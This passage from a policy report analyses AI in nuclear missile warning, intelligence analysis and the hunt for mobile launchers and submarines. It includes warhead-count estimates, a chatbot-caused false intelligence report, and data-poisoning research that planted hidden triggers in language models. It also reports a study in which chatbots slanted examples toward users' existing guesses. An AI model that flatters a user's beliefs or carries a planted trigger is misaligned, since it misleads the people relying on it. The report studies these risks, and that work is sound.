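where *q* is the probability of attack before the alarm, *d* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, *f* is its false-alarm rate, and *p* is the probability of attack after the alarm. The table adds a radar with the same error rates, and a crisis in which *q* has risen to one in a thousand.

| Situation | Real attacks per 100 million hours | False alarms per 100 million hours | Chance that the attack is real |
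|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, satellite alarm only | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Peacetime, satellite and radar agree, with independent errors | 98 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| Peacetime, both agree, but one false alarm in ten fools both | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| Peacetime, satellite alarm, but radar detects nothing | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Crisis, satellite alarm only | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Crisis, satellite alarm, but radar detects nothing | 990 | 1,000 | about 50% |

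Adding an independent sensor makes a warning far more reliable than improving the satellites does. Perfect detection by the satellites would raise the probability that a warning is real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, and cutting their false alarms tenfold would raise it to 50 per cent. Confirmation from an independent radar raises it to over 99.9 per cent, but most of that benefit disappears if even a tenth of the satellites' false alarms also trigger the radar. In the first-strike model, a leader with a threshold of 0.60 would still wait at 50 per cent, while one with a threshold of 0.30 would strike.

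Speed is not in the formula, but it can help indirectly by leaving time to wait for the radar. The radar detecting nothing is informative only once a real missile would have risen into its view.

The same alarm is more convincing when tension is high. This is logical if an attack has become a thousand times more likely, but *q* is a leader's guess, based partly on the kind of intelligence reports that AI now helps to write. If a frightened government puts *q* at one in a thousand when the true figure is still one in a million, it will be 99 per cent sure of an attack that has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. It will also be much less reassured when radar detects nothing, as the last row shows.

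Low tension between the superpowers probably made the 1979 false alarm easier to doubt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism to this calm. Tension was very high in 1983, but the small number of missiles reported gave Petrov a different reason to doubt his alarm.

The hypothetical false-alarm rate is low by historical standards. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about one every 3,300 hours. If *f* were that high and *q* were still one in a million, the probability that a single alarm meant a real attack would be about 0.3 per cent.

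### What AI could improve

Computers have done part of the work of missile warning for decades. The older American warning satellites removed most of the natural background on board and sent only about half a per cent of their infrared data to the ground. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) distinguishes such rule-based automation from deep learning, in which a program finds its own patterns in training data. Fixed rules work well on predictable inputs but poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. Today's American systems are semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026).

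The most obvious use for AI is telling missiles from everything else, which is called discrimination. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force that identifies likely missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

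AI might also help predict where a missile will land. Early in a flight, a warning system can often predict only a wide area, called a *threat fan*, and prediction is even harder for hypersonic gliders. In March 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine missiles, and the fan for one of them reached Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, officers held a threat assessment conference, which ended after five minutes when they determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Software that narrowed the fan sooner might have made the conference unnecessary.

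AI could also help with attack characterisation, or working out how many missiles are coming, what type they are, and what they are aimed at. These details affect the response, since a single missile might be an accident while hundreds aimed at missile silos would not be. But Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a real threat requires political and military context that the software may lack.

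These uses are mostly still planned. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced that it wanted technology that could combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to combine warning data and reduce false positives, but they base this on official statements and outside research, not on a system known to be in service.

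Past false alarms suggest how much such software could help. Better discrimination between missiles and other objects might well have prevented the threat assessment conference of October 1979, which was called after radar data on a falling rocket body led to a false report of a missile launch. But the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from the computers that processed and distributed warnings, not from the sensors. Engineers fixed these problems with fairly ordinary measures. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a separate test centre costing $16 million, a program that checked each outgoing message against its source, and a screen that showed NORAD what it was sending. After 1983, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle, so that sunlight could not cause false detections from both angles at once.

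### How AI could create common errors

An AI fusion system would sit between the sensors and the people, at the same stage where the two American faults occurred. Suppose it cuts the satellites' false alarms in the example from 1,000 to 100. If one in ten of these still coincides with a false radar alarm, 10 double false alarms remain against 98 real attacks, and an alarm from both sensors is right 91 per cent of the time instead of 50. But if one model interprets the data from both sensors and each of its mistakes appears in both, all 100 false alarms are double, and that figure is again 50 per cent.

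Separate models can also share errors if they learned from the same data. Developers have plenty of real data on single launches, since states often test missiles and launch satellites. American warning satellites also reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. But developers have only simulations of a large nuclear attack. If the satellite and radar models both train on the same simulation, they may both learn its assumptions, for instance that a real attack is always large. Petrov made this assumption when he correctly judged an alarm to be false, but a model that had learned it might dismiss a small attack that was real.

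Realistic simulations bring another danger, which is that they can fool people as well as train software. This is what happened in November 1979.

Warning systems also have difficulty with unfamiliar launches. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian–American research rocket launched to study the Northern Lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, had a different configuration from those usually flown from that site. Its speed, its altitude, the stage trailing behind it and the moment it dropped its nosecone happened to resemble those of an American Trident missile. It also crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding on that path could blind the radars before a larger attack.

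Satellite data showed Russia's leaders that no land-based missiles had left the United States. This probably reassured them, but they reportedly still tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes before ending the alert. A classifier that has to choose among known missiles would probably have matched the rocket to the same missile as the radars did. Developers can add an "unknown" category, which would reflect the uncertainty more accurately but offer little reassurance in a crisis.

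Deep-learning systems can also make errors harder to notice. In June 1980, officers doubted the warning partly because the numbers made no sense and differed between headquarters. Fusion software is designed to turn conflicting reports into one consistent picture, so it could remove this kind of clue. Operators would not be able to work out why an opaque model gave its answer in the few minutes available during an attack. They may also trust the result without questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias.

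Engineers can reduce these risks by training separate models on separate data, showing where the sensors disagree, and keeping a feed from each sensor that bypasses the AI. Saltini likewise finds AI most useful for narrow tasks when backed by a redundant system.

More satellites may help too. Several satellites at different angles would be much less likely to mistake the same patch of sunlit cloud for a missile, though shared software would be a weak point, as in the relay network. Hays notes that the main American warning satellites are formally certified for nuclear use, while some of the newer networks are not. Data from the certified satellites alone might justify waking the President, but he asks how much weight officers should give to data from uncertified sensors.

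### Who gets the time that AI saves?

The best argument for faster software is that it could give people more time to think. Hays writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would allow longer conferences with more decision-makers. Saving even a few minutes would help in a submarine attack. If a president had five minutes to decide and software saved another three, that time would rise by 60 per cent. The benefit is clearest when the software identifies a false alarm before anyone has to wake the President.

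However, software can speed up only the work that people and computers do to assess a warning. It cannot slow a missile or bring it above a radar's horizon sooner. Some of the assessment was already quick in 1979, when officers noticed the conflicting data within a minute.

Any minutes that AI saves may not give a leader more time to decide. Satellites roughly doubled American warning time in the early 1970s. Later that decade, the option to launch under attack became embedded in American war planning. In the view of the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, this weakened the important safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. At least some of the extra warning time thus became time to launch. China may be following a similar path if it wants the "early warning counterstrike" that the U.S. Department of Defense describes.

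The USSR also built satellites to extend its warning time, from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, but if Podvig is right, it still planned to wait for nuclear explosions before firing. Faster warning therefore makes a faster launch possible but not inevitable. Much depends on whether a state thinks its weapons and communications would survive an attack. If it doesn't, it has a strong reason to use every extra minute to prepare to launch.

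Procedures can also trigger a response automatically, leaving less time to check the warning. In June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force at any sign of a missile attack, so the bombers' engines were running before anyone had compared the warning with the sensors. In the same response, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Quick precautions protect aircraft that might have only minutes to escape, but an opponent may see these precautions and respond. When journalists asked whether American and Soviet alerts could trigger each other, a US defence official would not rule it out.

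Strategic Air Command then deliberately slowed its procedure by requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. A government that adopts AI could likewise protect the time it saves by requiring a check against the raw data before forces move.

Exercises could show whether the new software gives the leader more time to think. Staff would record when the leader joins the conference and when officers ask for a decision, with and without the software. If the leader joins two minutes earlier but the officers also ask for a decision two minutes earlier, the leader has gained no time.

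## What happens when AI-produced intelligence is wrong?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with a chatbot. Officials found the error shortly before the boarding and called it off. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

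### From a chatbot's answer to aircraft in the air

The intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest came from U.S. Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst missed the error and used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. The report then circulated within the military.

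Commanders treated the report as accurate and began planning. The extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) says that two of CNN's sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials did not look closely at the intelligence behind the report until then. The ship continued its voyage.

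| Stage | Check that could have caught the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest and the intercepts | The analyst missed the error |
| The report circulates | A second analyst reviews the sources | Not public |
| Commanders plan the boarding | Staff ask what the nuclear claim rests on | Preparations went ahead |
| Shortly before the boarding | Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

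The most important unknown is why officials took that last look. The system worked, though very late, if every boarding plan includes such a review, but the military was lucky if one officer happened to be suspicious. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The ship's name and destination are not public either.

A Pentagon official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department remained committed to "rigorous verification" of all intelligence, but would not discuss the case, citing operational security (*EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). China had made no comment by 19 September. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. They also asked whether other serious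 failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). The senators' letter relies on public reports, so it does not independently confirm the incident.

"Almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding could have gone badly, especially if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. But in late 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made parts thought to be bound for Iran's missile programme, and no war followed. The blogger Brittiney V (2026) recalls that case in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Boarding a Chinese ship during a regional war would have been riskier, but probably still several steps away from a war with China.

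### How a guess becomes a fact

Intelligence reports were losing their caveats as people passed them along long before chatbots existed. An analyst makes an inference and states the reasons for it and any doubts. The next person has to shorten the report, and the reasons and doubts are the easiest words to cut, so a claim can come to sound more certain without anyone lying. In an invented example, "the manifest lists a pump that could have nuclear uses" becomes "possible nuclear components" in a summary and "nuclear components" in a briefing.

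Even a caveat that reaches its readers may mean different things to them. In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

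Repetition makes a weak claim look strong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US defence intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. A reader who saw ten of those reports was still relying on one source.

Mistaking copied reports for independent ones can greatly inflate an estimate. Suppose a staff gives a 5 per cent chance that a ship is carrying nuclear parts, and that a report of such parts is four times as likely if they are on board as if they are not. One report raises the chance to about 17 per cent, and three independent reports would raise it to about 77 per cent. If the second and third reports merely copy the first, the correct figure is still 17 per cent, but a reader unaware of the copying will arrive at 77. The same mistake can inflate a leader's estimate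 of *p*, the chance of an imminent attack. An increase from 17 to 77 per cent would cause a leader with a first-strike threshold of 0.60 to strike instead of wait.

News coverage of the ship followed a similar pattern. Many outlets carried the story within days, but their accounts all go back to CNN's four sources, and at least one changed the story. CNN reported that officials looked into a report by a special operations analyst and discovered the use of AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published within a day while CNN's text was freely available, credits that discovery to the analyst, who was responsible for the mistake.

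Chatbots can also make careless intelligence work harder to recognize. A hasty note used to look hasty, which warned the reader, but a language model can give a careless guess the same headings and steady tone as a month's work. The standard format apparently helped the ship report pass as an ordinary one. Chatbots also speed up the work, and one of CNN's sources, quoted by Brittiney V, said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

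Software may also repeat its own errors. Once a false report is in a database, another analyst's chatbot can retrieve it and cite it as official reporting. The claim then appears well sourced, and correcting it means finding every document that used it.

Errors can also make an opponent look less dangerous than it is. A summary that leaves out the one intercept about launchers departing would lower *p* when it should rise. Such an error is less likely to cause a panicked first strike, but it could encourage a government to press its opponent harder than it would if it knew about the launchers. False alarms are probably discovered more often, because people check alarming reports before acting on them and rarely check reassuring ones.

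### Why human approval is not enough

A person was in charge at every stage of the ship incident. An analyst wrote the report and commanders ordered the preparations, so the process could have met a formal requirement for a human in the loop. But most of these people apparently saw only a finished report. Human approval adds protection when the person has information that the software did not use, or can at least see what it did use.

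Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 AI-assisted reports contain a serious error, and that only 5 of those errors can be detected from the text alone, for example because two paragraphs contradict each other. A reviewer who reads only the text can catch at most those 5. Adding two more such reviewers doesn't raise that limit, although three signatures make a report look safer. A single reviewer who checks the reports against their source documents and finds 80 per cent of the errors would catch 40.

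Requiring several signatures may even do harm, because the analyst expects a superior to find any mistakes, while the superior assumes the analyst has already checked. Another CNN source, quoted by Brittiney V, complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

### Experiments on automation bias

People often neglect evidence they can see once a machine has given them an answer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had instruments that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students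 without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe a much larger experiment they ran on a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive a suggestion and then keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied at random whether the suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI system, and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested. Changing an answer to match the AI, particularly when the AI was wrong, indicated automation bias. Keeping one's own answer when the AI was right suggested the opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*.

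People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task also affected how people used the advice.

This is a problem for armed forces, because a short introductory course might move people from mild distrust of AI to excessive trust. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", according to The Jerusalem Post. Many of them will know a little about AI, but few will know a lot. However, the participants in the study were ordinary adults with no training in aircraft recognition and nothing to lose by being wrong. Officers might be more careful, or they might defer more readily to a system issued by their own service.

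Two newer studies used language models. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school that found people spent less and less time checking a model's answers, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". In the study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people short reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, people with access to it scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone. They scored 15 points lower when it was wrong.

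On those figures, consulting the chatbot does more good than harm on average if it is right more than about 38 per cent of the time. This is a fair argument for using one, but it is less persuasive for intelligence on nuclear weapons, where a single error can outweigh many small gains.

The other study, from Princeton, examined how chatbots agree with their users. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that a popular chatbot's default behaviour left people more confident but "no closer to the truth". Participants had to discover the rule behind a series of numbers by testing examples. The chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the rule a person already had in mind, so wrong guesses went uncorrected. People who received examples without this slant found the rule about five times as often. An analyst who already suspects a ship, and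 asks a chatbot whether its manifest is consistent with a nuclear programme, could likewise become more confident in a mistaken suspicion.

Far fewer published experiments have tested serving analysts with access to classified files, so nobody outside government can say how well these results apply to them. Expertise may not fully protect them. Defense One quotes a warning that such tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" they need to spot rare exceptions.

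There is also older evidence from combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. Trained soldiers were in the loop, but they had little time to check the classification and no good independent way to do so.

### When someone wants the intelligence to be wrong

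An opponent can also cause errors deliberately, for example by altering what the sensors record. Since the early 2010s, researchers have changed images in the laboratory so slightly that a person doesn't notice but a classifier gives the wrong answer. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used a few stickers to make a classifier mistake a physical stop sign for a speed limit sign. Such attacks are easiest with a copy of the classifier, which an enemy usually lacks, and changes in distance, angle or light can make them fail.

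Deception in war has been cruder. In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at Engels, a base for aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. Many observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as an example of how to confuse software that looks for an aircraft's outline. It is not publicly known how much the tyres confused any such software.

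False position data has also appeared in a tense situation between nuclear-armed states. In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British and a Dutch warship sailing from Odesa almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, Russia's naval base in Crimea. Somebody had fed false transponder signals into the tracking system, and live webcams showed both ships still tied up in Odesa. Fusion software that accepted the signals as accurate would have reported a serious NATO provocation, which a check of the webcams would have disproved.

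A second method is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data. The attacker may want to make the model less accurate overall or to plant a hidden trigger, such as a mark that makes a detector ignore any vehicle bearing it. In a 2025 experiment, Alexandra Souly and colleagues used only 250 malicious documents to plant a trigger in language models. Roughly the same number worked for small models and for ones more than 20 times larger, so a huge training set gave less protection than might be expected. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice. There is no solid public evidence that anyone has poisoned a military intelligence model.

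Attempts to mislead public chatbots are under way. A pro-Russian group of websites called the Pravda network publishes millions of articles, apparently more for software than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. In another 2025 study, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates and concluded that the chatbots mostly went wrong on obscure questions, for which few reliable pages existed. Intelligence work involves many obscure questions, so this finding offers it only limited reassurance. Some of the material reaches chatbots through web searches, so it can affect their answers even if it was not in their training data.

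A third method is to fabricate the evidence. In March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to show a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. It was poorly made, and he denied it almost at once. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and US share prices briefly dipped. Convincing fake satellite images have so far been better documented in research than in war. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues used AI to generate satellite images of a Tacoma neighbourhood that made it look like Seattle or Beijing.

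Intelligence agencies are harder to fool than the public because they know which of their own satellites took a picture. They are easier to fool when they rely on commercial images, leaked recordings or social media, as analysts increasingly do. Fakes also give people a reason to reject genuine evidence. If a government in a crisis publishes a real image of its missile launchers in their garrison, the other side may dismiss it as synthetic, in which case the image does not lower *p*.

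Adversaries also face the risk of AI errors. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked user whose work with Claude included a program to track American naval positions from public information. An opponent that misjudges where a carrier is, or why it has moved, can be as dangerous as one that judges correctly.

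### What makes checking work

Human analysts make terrible mistakes even when they don't use AI. Curveball is one example, and the strike on the school in Minab is probably another. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Software is good at finding such notes, even after searching hundreds of files, and a commander can use it to generate arguments against a conclusion that junior officers would rather not challenge.

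A useful checking program would look for a passage in the sources that supports each sentence of a draft, and mark the sentences that have none. For the ship report, it would have had to find a line in the manifest or an intercept that showed nuclear parts. It might have found none, and the analyst could then have stopped the report. But it might instead have repeated the original misreading. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two language models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that a second model is a weaker check than a second source.

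The senators want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Human analysts have never met such a standard, and an agency that promised to meet it would have to give up AI or no longer admit its mistakes. A more realistic goal is to measure how often errors get through and make the dangerous ones easy to find. Four things seem to matter most for achieving that goal.

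*Provenance* is a record of where each claim came from. A reader should be able to open the original source and tell whether "nuclear components" is a quotation from a manifest, an analyst's judgement or a model's inference. American intelligence rules already require analysts to separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. But different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI tools and safety procedures, and Schuler recounts that CNN found no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

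The record also shows whether sources are independent. If three reports all lead back to the same chatbot answer, the reader can count them as one. For a suspicious cargo, an independent source might be a photograph of the loading or the exporter's paperwork, as long as the chatbot had not already used it.

Confidence is harder to convey. The rules for US intelligence analysts assign numerical ranges to words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, a standard Kent's colleagues lacked. A language model will also give a percentage when asked, but that figure needs testing against real outcomes, as a detector's score does. Once tested, it should accompany the claim in every summary.

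Verifying intelligence takes time and people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He also said that military targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and in three cases the respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

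The time available to check AI-produced intelligence depends on what it is about. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers less than 700 kilometres in a day, so a navy can usually follow it while analysts recheck the manifest. A report that missile launchers have left their garrison may allow some hours, and a missile warning allows minutes. In the slower cases, it makes sense to check before aircraft take off, because the other side can see the aircraft but cannot know that a chatbot's output prompted the flight.

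## Can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

AI is probably making mobile missile launchers easier to find, but it has done much less to expose submarines in the open ocean. There is no public evidence that any state could find and destroy all of a major rival's hidden nuclear weapons at once. However, a government that merely expects the enemy to find its weapons may take alarming steps to protect them.

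### Why hidden weapons make a crisis safer

A state that wants its nuclear weapons to survive an attack can put them behind concrete, build many of them, or hide them. Concrete silos protect missiles less than they used to. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarizes research by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened missile silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. A government can still fire its silo-based missiles before the enemy's warheads land, but then it has to decide within minutes whether to trust a warning.

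A government with hidden weapons doesn't face that deadline. It can wait to find out whether the warning is real and still be able to retaliate. In the first-strike model, concealment raises the attacker's *F* and lowers the owner's *S*, so both sides have less reason to strike first.

Britain relies entirely on submarines to carry its nuclear weapons, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. The United States does not, because driving nuclear weapons on public roads seemed politically impossible there, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

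### Watching a launcher from space

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Cameras could have observed all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year, so an attacker who wants to watch a whole force needs radar.

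Synthetic aperture radar can image a parked launcher, and moving-target radar can follow one on the road. It uses the Doppler effect, because an echo from a moving truck returns at a slightly different frequency from an echo off the road. This difference is hard to measure from orbit because the satellite moves at more than 7 kilometres a second, which shifts every echo far more than the truck's motion does. Canada's RADARSAT-2 has still detected cars moving at 8 kilometres an hour.

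When a launcher parks, it disappears from moving-target radar. The satellite then has to find it again in an image, and software has to decide whether it is the same launcher. Suppose the software has to make a match every 15 minutes and is right 99 per cent of the time. After a day, or 96 matches, the chance that it has followed the original launcher throughout is only about 38 per cent (0.99 to the power of 96). The software might find a lost launcher again later, but an attacker would not know which tracks were wrong.

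The time between satellite passes over a target, called the revisit interval, depends mostly on the number of satellites. The company Planet has 21 SkySat camera satellites, which together pass over a given target about six times a day, or once every four hours on average. Planet intends to raise that to 30 times a day, or every 48 minutes.

Radar coverage used to be far too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a constellation of 21 military radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each can search about a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the study, so matching that constellation would take about 2,100 of them. They would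 cost $10–21 billion before launch, which a large military power could afford.

### How many warheads it takes to hit a moving truck

If a launcher moves at speed *v* and nobody has seen it for time *t*, it could be anywhere within a radius of *v* × *t* of its last known position. The circle's area grows with the square of the time. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher unseen for 15 minutes could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres and an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the radius is 40 kilometres and the area is about 5,000 square kilometres.

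If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, it covers about 50 square kilometres. The real distance depends on the warhead's power, the height of the explosion and how sturdy the vehicle is. Dividing the area where the launcher could be by the area one warhead covers gives a minimum of 7 warheads after 15 minutes and 100 after an hour. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so covering every spot would take about 10 warheads after 15 minutes and more than 120 after an hour.

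The launcher also keeps moving while the attacking missile is in flight. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. The table uses 20 minutes, which favours the attacker, and leaves out the overlap. Each warhead covers an 8-kilometre stretch of road.

| Time since last sighting when the missile is fired | Radius when the warheads land | Area | Minimum warheads, open country | Minimum warheads, single road |
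|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 13 km | 560 km² | 12 | 4 |
| 15 minutes | 23 km | 1,710 km² | 35 | 6 |
| 60 minutes | 53 km | 8,940 km² | 178 | 14 |

Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker needs between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or drive off them. Most terrain falls between the last two columns, because roads branch but a heavy launcher can't cross a swamp or a steep hillside. By the middle row's figures, attacking 100 launchers would take 3,500 warheads in open country, about twice as many as the United States had deployed in 2025, or 600 if each launcher is confined to one known road.

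The attacker could use fewer warheads if it could send its missile a new aim point in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy would jam the updates or divert the warhead. A ballistic missile also releases its warheads about 10 minutes after launch, and they cannot manoeuvre after that. So even with perfect tracking, the attacker would need new missiles that could use the tracking data in flight.

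### What AI contributes to the hunt

AI can shorten the time since the last sighting, because software reads an image sooner than a person would. It can also rule out parts of the circle, for example by combining the radar track with a map of bridges strong enough for the launcher, the routes the unit took in past exercises, and an intercepted radio signal. If this ruled out 90 per cent of the area in the middle row, the minimum would fall from 35 warheads to 4. Winter-Levy thinks AI could plausibly shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. He points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have pictures to train models on.

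Fetter and Sankaran describe an American research effort to train software to spot preparations for missile launches in North Korea and elsewhere, and to track the missiles in a crisis. There is no public evidence of how well the software works.

The main difficulty is again that the targets are rare. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies a million ordinary vehicles per launcher, which is reasonable for a large country but too high for a remote missile base. An attacker who could not tell the false targets from the real ones would have to fire at them all.

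Software can also overestimate its own accuracy. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen from a low angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but put its own success rate at 90 per cent. Image recognition has improved a great deal since that test in 2021, but an attacker still could not be sure that the software would work on launchers under wartime camouflage that was missing from its training data.

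### Listening for submarines

Seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so a radar satellite cannot detect a submarine at depth. Sound travels much farther underwater, so navies mostly use it to hunt submarines.

*Passive sonar* is a set of underwater microphones. Sound from a submarine's pumps and propeller reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and the listener uses these differences to find the submarine's direction. The listener can then work out the distance by moving and measuring again. To make submarines quieter, designers mount the machinery on supports that keep vibration away from the hull. Missile submarines had become so quiet by 2009 that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic.

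*Active sonar* sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But a submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*), which gives the submarine time to leave.

Sonar operators face the same choice of threshold as image analysts. Suppose 10,000 sensors each decide once a second whether they hear a submarine, and each gives a false alarm once in a million decisions. That would produce 864 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the sensors would also miss the quietest submarines.

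Machine learning can ease this trade-off. A submarine's machinery tends to produce faint, steady tones, while much of the ocean's noise is random. If a computer adds up the sound over time, the tones build up faster than the noise, and recording for four times as long makes them stand out roughly twice as clearly. A trained program might also recognise a pattern of tones that a fixed rule would miss, or tell a submarine from a distant cargo ship. However, the submarine moves and the paths that sound takes through the water keep changing, which limits how long a recording is useful. Warming seas also alter the way sound travels, as *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines, so a program trained on old recordings might gradually get worse.

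*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the main technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and AI. Only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

### Magnets, wakes and underwater drones

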